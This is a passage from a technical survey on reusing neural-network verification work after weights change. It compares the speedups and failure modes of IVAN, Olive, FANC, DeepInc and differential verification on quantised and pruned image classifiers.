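| CIFAR-10, wide | int16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 2 |
| | int8 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | int16 | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 0 |
| | int8 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1 |

The paper gives an overall geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for these classifiers, although the ten figures in the IVAN column have a geometric mean of 2.2. The mean is 2.9 for int16 and 1.6 for int8. Rounding to int8 is coarser and changes the network more, so the old tree fits it less well.

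Reorder gave a geometric mean speedup of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for reuse. On the wide network with int8 rounding, reuse alone ran at 0.75 times the speed of starting from scratch, and reorder alone was faster than the full method. The old splits were evidently a poor match for the rounded network, and a search that starts from the old leaves can't undo them.

Reuse gave a speedup of 2.51 on the first network, above the limit of 2, which assumes that both networks need the same tree. The rounded network may have needed a larger tree from scratch than the old one. Calls at the leaves may also be faster than calls near the root, because more neurons are fixed.

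IVAN hardly speeds up easy queries. On the first network with int16 rounding, 86 of the 98 solved queries had old trees with at most five nodes, and their total time fell only from 19.1 to 18.1 seconds. The total for the other twelve fell from 160 to 23 seconds.

One of those twelve queries had the paper's highest speedup, 43. Pruning cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28, of which 14 were leaves that needed a bounding call, and the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. (The 28 is probably 27, because a tree in which every split makes two parts has an odd number of nodes.) Without this query, the speedup on that network would be about 2.7 instead of 4.4.

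Other rows depend even more on single queries. On the first CIFAR-10 network, for each type of rounding, the baseline solved only one query whose old tree had more than five nodes, and nearly all of the time saved came from that query. All ten rows together had only 64 such queries. The speedups are therefore good evidence that IVAN can help, but they show only roughly how much.

For ACAS Xu, the baseline was RefineZono, a verifier that splits inputs instead of neurons. IVAN's speedups in total time were 9.5x with int16 and 3.1x with int8. With int16, the queries that needed more than five nodes took 305 seconds in total from scratch and 32 seconds with IVAN. The paper reports a geometric mean speedup of 3.8x, which may be an average over individual queries, since the geometric mean of 9.5 and 3.1 is 5.4.

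None of these figures seems to include the time for the first verification, since the 1.7-second query could hardly have included a search of 345 nodes on the original network. Leaving that time out is fair if the team needed to verify the original network anyway. If the team verified it only to get the trees, and each version would take equally long to verify from scratch, a speedup of 2.4 saves time overall from the second updated version onwards.

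Ugare and colleagues chose α and θ with an automatic tuner and don't mention tuning on a separate set of queries, so the speedups may be slightly overstated. In a test on the first network, the full method depended less on these settings than reorder alone. With θ = 0, reorder alone gave no speedup, while the full method was still about 2.5 times faster than the baseline.

Gurobi's built-in warm start, which passes an earlier solution to the mixed-integer solver as a starting point, made little difference.

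The answers apply to a network with rounded weights and otherwise exact arithmetic. A chip that runs an int8 network may also round the values passed from layer to layer, which can change the outputs again. The query would have to include that rounding to give a guarantee for the chip.

### When the weights change too much

To find out where IVAN stops helping, Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, 5% or 10% and verified 100 properties for each network and size of change.

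| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN was faster than the baseline on every network when the weights were changed by 2%, but slower on four of the five when they were changed by 10%. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change alters a network more than quantisation or fine-tuning usually does, because those affect some layers much more than others. However, they did not test fine-tuning, and how much it changes the weights depends on how long the training continues.

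A second team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested IVAN on other changes in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, using it as a baseline for their own method, which the next section covers. Their 1,445 queries covered five image classifiers after int8 rounding or weight pruning. In the main experiment, which covered 15 combinations of network and change, IVAN was between 1.6 and 3.6 times faster than an LP-based search from scratch. It also solved 105 queries that the search from scratch did not.

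These results may apply only to the reuse step. Zhang and colleagues describe IVAN as starting from the leaves of the old tree, and they mention a better order of splits as future work. In 12 of the 15 combinations, the speedup was between 1.59 and 1.98, just below the limit for reuse alone. The choice of queries also helped, because they sized each region so that the old tree would have many nodes, usually between 100 and 500.

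In a further test, they removed more weights from two of the CIFAR-10 networks, and the method failed badly.

| Weights set to zero | First network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A speedup of 0.02 means that IVAN took 50 times as long as starting from scratch. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between the networks. The size of the slowdown suggests, more specifically, that IVAN spent the extra time on leaves of the old tree that the changed network didn't need. A tree with 100 to 500 nodes has about 50 to 250 leaves, and reuse has to go through all of them even if the changed network needs no split, in which case a search from scratch takes one bounding call.

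The percentage of changed weights does not reliably predict whether reusing old trees will save time. On two MNIST networks, IVAN was still 2.3 and 2.9 times faster than the baseline after 12% of the weights were removed. It is safer to test a few queries with and without the old trees before reusing them for a whole batch.

The verifier could first bound the whole query once, without any splits, and load the old tree only if that fails. This adds one bounding call and avoids the worst case just described. With a second core, it could also run a search from scratch alongside the one that reuses the tree and accept whichever result comes first, as in a portfolio of two solvers.

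### A slow baseline and the move to GPUs

The baseline in both sets of experiments solves a linear program for each subproblem. In IVAN's best case, the search from scratch took 75.5 seconds for 345 nodes, or about 0.22 seconds per node, on a network with only 512 neurons. At that rate, avoiding a few hundred solver calls saves a lot of time.

Current verifiers take far less time per subproblem, because they bound large batches on a GPU without linear programs. In α,β-CROWN, a tree with 345 nodes would fill only a small part of one batch. Solving from scratch would take at least nine passes through the network, because the number of open subproblems can at most double each time, while starting from IVAN's 14 leaves would take one. But each pass may be so short that loading the network, searching for counterexamples and computing the first bounds take up most of the time in both cases.

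A search with millions of subproblems fills the batches, so its time is again roughly proportional to the number of subproblems. Reuse alone could then save up to half of that time, and pruning the tree could save more, if the new network is similar enough.

Other work confirms that a smaller search still saves time on a GPU. Davis and Wu tested their short conflicts in α,β-CROWN on an Nvidia A100, using image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters. The conflicts reduced the average time for UNSAT queries on all four benchmarks. They had no effect on SAT queries, because an attack found a counterexample to each one before the search began. Reusing a tree would not have sped up those queries either.

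No published experiment appears to have tested tree reuse for a changed network on a current GPU verifier. Ladner and colleagues list seven earlier methods that α,β-CROWN builds on, none of which reuses the search from another network. Zhang and colleagues compared IVAN with α,β-CROWN and found IVAN faster in 14 of 15 combinations. But they ran α,β-CROWN from scratch on a cloud machine with 60 virtual CPUs and mention no GPU, so the comparison leaves out the batching that makes the tool fast. In that setting, α,β-CROWN was between 0.98 and 2.28 times as fast as the LP-based search.

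The closest test comes from De Palma and colleagues, who added leaf caching to a PyTorch-based verifier. They changed only the input region, not the network. Caching helped on small networks but not on those with 25,000 neurons or more. The largest network IVAN was tested on had fewer than 10,000 neurons, so its speedups may not carry over to larger ones.

A GPU version would also have to save the slopes that α,β-CROWN tunes for each subproblem in the first run, or tune them again when it restarts from the old leaves. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's measurements for a small digit classifier gave 0.37 MB per subproblem, and at that size saving the slopes for 100,000 leaves would take 37 GB. The old slopes would be safe to use with the new weights, because the lower line αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1 once the verifier has recomputed the neuron's bounds. They would probably also be a good starting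 point for further tuning if the weights have changed only slightly. For very large trees, it may be better to store only the splits and tune the slopes again.

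## Other ways to carry a proof to a changed network

IVAN, described by Ugare and colleagues, carries over a set of splits by starting the new search from a modified copy of the old tree. Other methods carry over a search order, sets of safe values at an inner layer, the contradictions that closed each branch, facts about a simplified network, or a bound on how much the outputs have changed. The methods differ in how large a change they tolerate and how much time they lose when the change is too large.

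### Searching the most suspicious leaves first

An update can turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one. If one of 100 old leaves contains a violating input, a verifier that takes the leaves in arbitrary order will bound about 50 of them, on average, before it reaches that leaf. Olive, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, starts from the leaves of the old tree, as IVAN does, but ranks them before bounding them.

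1. Put all leaves of the old tree in a list.
2. Take the deepest leaf. If several are equally deep, take the one with the lowest bound.
3. Compute its bound with the new weights. If this turns up a real violating input, answer SAT and stop. If the bound proves the leaf, drop it.
4. Otherwise split the leaf, check both parts in the same way, and put any unproved part back in the list.
5. When the list is empty, answer UNSAT.

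More neurons have a fixed phase in a deep leaf, so the bounds are more precise and an apparent violation is more likely to be real. A low bound means the old network may have come close to a violation in that leaf.

The greedy version can get stuck, because every split produces even deeper parts, which go to the front of the list. Olive's balanced version therefore treats the leaves like slot machines with unknown payouts. Each unproved leaf has a reward

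R = σ · depth/K + (1 − σ) · p/p_min,

where K is the number of neurons, p the leaf's bound, p_min the lowest bound in the old tree (a negative number) and σ a weight, normally 0.5. The tool adds a bonus for leaves below which it has searched little, then continues with the leaf that has the highest total. In a small example from the paper where the old tree was misleading, the greedy version needed six bounding calls to find a violating input and the balanced version four.

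With these settings, depth hardly affects the reward. In a network with 512 neurons, depth adds about 0.01 to the reward of a leaf at depth 10, whereas the bound can add up to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on only one of the two. On 375 queries, the bound-only version was 7.7 times faster than IVAN on average and the depth-only version 5.3 times. However, the published values of σ for these versions contradict the formula, so it isn't certain which result belongs to which version.

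The ranking can't affect correctness, because the tool still has to prove every leaf before it answers UNSAT. For the same reason, the ranking saves no time on UNSAT queries, where Olive was about as fast as IVAN. The gains come from SAT queries, and Olive answered one of them more than 400 times faster. The table covers the 15 combinations of network and change from the main experiment and gives wall-clock speedups over an LP-based search from scratch.

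| Method | Median of the 15 average speedups | Highest average | Queries solved that the search from scratch did not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN | 1.9 | 3.6 | 105 |
| Olive, greedy | 2.8 | 34.9 | 78 |
| Olive, balanced | 2.8 | 36.0 | 85 |

Both versions of Olive had a higher average speedup than IVAN in 14 of the 15 combinations, yet they solved fewer additional queries within the limit of 1,000 seconds. It is unclear why. (Two of the 15 combinations have identical figures for all three tools, which looks like a copying error.)

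Part of Olive's gain may come from how it ranks subproblems rather than from the old network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two ranking criteria in an ordinary search, with no old tree. On SAT queries about two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the ranking alone gave median speedups of about 2.5 and 3 times over the unranked search. A ranked search from scratch would be a fairer baseline for Olive.

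### Moving templates to the new network

A year before IVAN, *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) transferred templates from one network to another. Its tool, FANC, is meant for families of queries about one image, such as those covering all positions of a small patch.

1. On the old network, make templates at layer k. For one digit classifier, FANC divides the image into 16 squares and makes one template from each, varying only the pixels in that square.
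2. Run the original image through the first k layers of the new network, and widen each template to include a small box around the resulting values.
3. Check with the new weights that each widened template is still safe from layer k to the output, and discard those that fail.
4. Pass each query through the first k layers of the new network and match it against the remaining templates as usual.

The four-pixel network from "Sharing proofs between input regions" shows why the second step helps. It has two neurons a and b, the output y = a + b, and a template that keeps both neurons between 1.4 and 2.6, so y is at least 2.8, as required. Suppose an update multiplies all the weights into a by 1.1. The patch queries now give a values from 1.65 to 2.75, which no longer fit in the template. The original image gives a = 2.2 and b = 2, and adding a box of 0.6 in each direction around this point widens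 the template's range for a to 1.4 to 2.8. The lower limits haven't changed, so y is still at least 2.8, and all four queries match.

If the update had instead changed the output to y = 0.9a + b, the template would only guarantee y ≥ 2.66, and FANC would discard it. The patch queries would still be safe, since their values of a and b are at least 1.5, which gives y ≥ 2.85, but the verifier would have to pass each query through the whole network.

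A match is a valid proof because the third step uses the new weights. FANC also proves every query that DeepZ, its underlying verifier, proves. DeepZ is incomplete, so answering the remaining queries exactly still requires a complete verifier.

On four image classifiers with weights rounded to 8 or 16 bits, FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than DeepZ, with a median speedup of 1.55. These figures leave out the time for making the templates. When Ugare and colleagues counted the full time for verifying the original network and one rounded version, the speedups ranged from 0.99 to 2.35.

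They also removed the smallest weights in each layer, in steps. To measure how much two networks differ, they compared the values at every layer for a sample of images. The number c in the next table is the largest relative difference they found. If a layer used to produce the values 2.0 and 1.0 and now produces 2.1 and 0.9, the relative difference is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05.

| Weights set to zero | Fully connected digit network: c | Speedup | Convolutional digit network: c | Speedup |
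|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003 | 2.72 | 0.0005 | 1.49 |
| 40% | 0.047 | 2.80 | 0.017 | 1.48 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 2.78 | 0.086 | 1.49 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Computing c takes only a few ordinary runs of both networks, so it is a quick warning sign. However, no single threshold works for every network. At c = 0.16, templates had nearly stopped helping on the first network but worked as well as before on the second.

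FANC's worst result here is a loss of 3%, while IVAN took up to 50 times as long as a fresh search after 12% of the weights were removed. These results show that a failed template adds little time, because the verifier checks it once and discards it, whereas a verifier that starts from an old tree has to work through every leaf. They don't show that templates remain useful after larger changes than trees do, because the networks and the ways of removing weights differed.

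Most of FANC's speedup comes from reusing the old network's templates, though templates also help when the verifier makes them from scratch. Over the original and nine pruned versions of the fully connected network, DeepZ took 298 seconds per image and FANC took 171, including 11 seconds for making the templates. Making new templates for each version would have raised FANC's total to about 272 seconds, if they had matched equally often.

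Carried templates should also save time on much smaller families of queries. Based on the earlier figures for a digit network, a new template saved more time than it took to make only after about 35 queries. Checking an existing template takes less time than one ordinary query, so a carried template would save time overall after two queries.

FANC gave no overall speedup when the query was a single region in which every pixel can change slightly, since each template then applies to too few queries. Ugare and colleagues also left out networks without robust training, because DeepZ could rarely prove anything about them, even before the change.

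### Rechecking old contradictions

A solver that works with linear equations can keep the contradiction that closed each branch. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeepInc, which does this. DeepInc is built on Marabou and uses the Reluplex procedure, which closes a branch as UNSAT when one of its equations can't hold within the current bounds. Suppose a branch requires s ≥ 3 and contains the equation s = 2u − v, where u and v lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is at most 2, so the branch is UNSAT.

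For each closed branch, DeepInc stores the phases fixed by splitting, the location of the contradictory equation, and the variables that the equations were solved for. On the new network, it fixes the same phases, solves the new equations for the same variables and goes straight to the equation at that location. If the new equation is s = 3.1u − v, the right-hand side can reach 3.1 and the contradiction is gone. DeepInc then uses linear programs to tighten the bounds. If the new upper bound on u in this branch is 0.9, the right-hand side is at most 2.79 and the branch is UNSAT again. Otherwise, the branch needs further search. Where the old run found a violating input, DeepInc looks for a new one in that branch and nearby ones.

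Every equation and bound comes from the new weights, so a contradiction that still holds is a valid proof. The method requires that only the weights have changed, so that each old neuron corresponds to exactly one new neuron. Yang and colleagues explain that they could not simply borrow incremental methods from Boolean logic, because those methods assume that only a few constraints change, while an update to a network may change every constraint slightly.

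In the reported results, DeepInc was faster than solving from scratch in most cases, by up to several orders of magnitude when a property held both before and after the change. Tree reuse can't achieve such a large speedup if both networks need the same tree, because it repeats the work at each leaf. In Reluplex, a single leaf may take a long search through possible values, and DeepInc replaces that search with one targeted check. The advantage would probably be much smaller over a current verifier, which bounds a leaf in one pass. DeepInc was slower when a small change to the weights substantially changed the network's behaviour and made the new query harder.

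### Keeping facts from a simplified network

Some verifiers change the network themselves, merging neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the forbidden outputs are the high ones and the small network is safe, the original is safe too. If the verifier finds an input that violates the property in the small network but not in the original, it undoes some of the merging and tries again. Yang and colleagues list this loop among the uses for incremental solving. *Residual reasoning*, which was designed for this loop, keeps what the verifier has proved about the smaller network so that the next round only has to search the rest.

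Take a network with inputs between 0 and 1:

a = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

b = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

y = a + b

Outputs of 7 or more are forbidden. Merging a and b, using the larger of their two weights for each input, gives m = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) and the output 2m, which is never below y. In the half with x₁ ≤ 0.5, 2m is at most 6, so that half is UNSAT. In the other half, the input (1, 1) gives 2m = 8 but only y = 6 in the original network, so it is a false alarm. The verifier then returns to the original network and searches only the half with x₁ ≥ 0.5. Since y is at most 6 there, the whole query is UNSAT.

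The first half needs no second proof because undoing a merge can only lower the output. An ordinary update can also raise the output, so the method doesn't apply to fine-tuning or rounding in general. Facts about phases need more care than facts about input ranges, because a merged neuron can be in a different phase from a neuron it replaces. For example, merging ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) would give ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 0), the merged neuron is active but the second original neuron is inactive.

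The method loses time if nearly every small network produces a false alarm, because the verifier then runs several searches and still has to solve the original query. Even when the method works, the savings can be modest. Ugare and colleagues report a speedup of 1.25 on a fully connected network for an earlier method that groups neurons and transfers a proof from the smaller network to the original.

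### Bounding the difference between two networks

*Differential verification* bounds how far apart the outputs of the old and new networks can be for any input in a region. Verifiers such as ReluDiff and its successor NeuroDiff compute this bound directly from the two networks, without an old search tree.

Computing a range for each output and subtracting would give very loose bounds on the difference. Suppose a neuron's input changes from z = x to z′ = 0.9x, with x between 0 and 10. The ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 9, so subtracting them only shows that z − z′ is between −9 and 10. But both versions of the neuron receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which is between 0 and 1.

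A verifier can follow this difference from layer to layer. If the old layer computes z = Wx + b and the new one z′ = W′x′ + b′, then

z′ − z = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the effect of the changed weights and constants. A ReLU never increases a difference, because replacing negative values with zero either keeps two numbers the same distance apart or brings them closer.

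The verifier also needs the old proof's margin to turn such a bound into a proof about the new network. Suppose the score is the correct label's output minus another label's, and the old run proved a score of at least 0.8 throughout the region. If the update changes this score by at most 0.5, the new score is at least 0.3, so the property still holds and the verifier doesn't need to search.

If 0.5 is instead the limit for each output separately, the correct label's output could fall by 0.5 while the other rises by 0.5, reducing the score by 1.0. The old proof then guarantees only that the score is at least −0.2, which isn't enough. For example, outputs of 3.0 and 2.2 could become 2.5 and 2.7. Because the two changes may never occur together, this is not a counterexample, and the verifier has to check the new network in another way. It is therefore better to bound the change in the score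 itself.

Ugare and colleagues note that differential verification can't directly prove that the new network is robust. The proof also needs the old network's margin, which an ordinary run may not provide. A verifier stops splitting a part as soon as the bound on the score there reaches zero, so the smallest margin over all leaves may be 0.001. To get a margin of 0.8, the first run has to prove the stronger property that the score is at least 0.8, which may take a much larger tree. This is worth considering if many updates will follow, because a single bound on the change can then settle every property on the same region that has enough margin.

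Another way is to prove that the old and new networks choose the same label everywhere in a region. If the old network is robust there, the new one is too, whatever the margin. *Revisiting Differential Verification* examines such equivalence questions for pruned and retrained networks and investigates which ones differential reasoning solves efficiently.

### What survives each kind of change

| Change | What stays the same | What a verifier can reuse |
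|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights | All neurons, usually with similar values | Splits and their order, templates, old contradictions, margins |
| Setting weights to zero | All neurons, but their values may shift a lot | The same, if the effect on the values is small |
| Removing whole neurons | The other neurons | Splits on the other neurons, once the program has matched them up |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | All hidden layers, exactly | All bounds on hidden neurons, and all matches with templates |
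| Retraining from a new start | The inputs and the property | Input splits, and old violating inputs as tests |

Fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the most to reuse. Every query still produces the same values at the template layer, so the earlier matches still hold. If the verifier can prove the template again with the new last layer, all the matching queries are UNSAT. With a match rate of 94%, as on the digit network in the earlier section, one check would settle about 686 of 729 patch queries. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

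Learned conflicts are less reliable even here. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* proves reuse correct only for refinements on the same network. A conflict that holds for every input in the region, violating or not, would still hold after a change to the last layer, but one that depends on the forbidden outputs might not.

If an update deletes neuron 13, the old tree's branches "13 active" and "13 inactive" no longer describe anything in the new network. The later neurons may also be renumbered, so the old neuron 14 becomes the new 13. A program that matches neurons by number would then apply most of the old splits to the wrong neurons.

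The program can get around this in two ways. It can record which new neuron corresponds to which old one, and remove each split on a deleted neuron by keeping one of the two subtrees below it, much as IVAN does with bad splits. Or it can leave the deleted neuron in place and set its outgoing weights to zero. The network then computes the same outputs as if the neuron were gone, and the layers keep their old sizes. Either way, the remaining splits still cover the whole query.

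A proof is harder to carry over to a network retrained from scratch, because the new neurons have no natural counterparts in the old network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, and 200 neurons can be ordered in about 10³⁷⁵ ways. Even two networks that behave identically could therefore have completely different search trees. Starting from the old leaves would still be correct, but the splits would be no better than random. Old templates would describe the values of unrelated neurons, and the difference between the two networks would probably be too large for any margin.

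Input splits are an exception, since "x₁ below 0.5" means the same for every network. For a network with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, the old division of the input region may still be a reasonable starting point. The experiments with Olive and FANC don't cover removed neurons or retraining from scratch, so these conclusions are inferred from how the methods work.

### Limiting the loss when reuse fails

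Olive fails in the same way as IVAN when the network has changed too much. After Zhang and colleagues removed 7% or 12% of the weights from two CIFAR-10 networks, both versions of Olive had exactly the same speedups as IVAN, between 0.02 and 0.13. A better order doesn't help when most of the old leaves are unnecessary. DeepInc can similarly lose time by solving linear programs for old contradictions that no longer hold.

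Cheap checks should therefore come first:

1. Run any old violating inputs through the new network. One that still violates the property settles the query as SAT.
2. If the old proof has a useful margin, bound the change in the score once.
3. Bound the whole new query without any splits.
4. If an old tree exists, bound a few of its inner nodes before going to the leaves.

The last check can save many calls. In a balanced tree with 128 leaves, each of the eight nodes three levels below the root has 16 leaves under it. Checking all eight nodes takes eight bounding calls, and each node the verifier proves removes the need to check its 16 leaves. If the verifier proves most of the nodes, the new network is evidently easier to verify than one would expect from the old tree, and a search from scratch is the better choice. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works.

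With only one core, the verifier can alternate between reusing the old work and searching from scratch, a minute at a time. This takes about twice as long as the faster of the two would alone, which is much better than 50 times as long. But if reuse is 1.8 times as fast as a fresh search, which is a typical gain, alternating takes 2/1.8 ≈ 1.1 times as long as the fresh search. Alternating therefore makes sense only when reuse might cause a large slowdown.

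The program must keep the two searches separate. It can accept UNSAT only when one of them has covered the whole query on its own, because half of the old leaves and half of a new tree together may not cover it.
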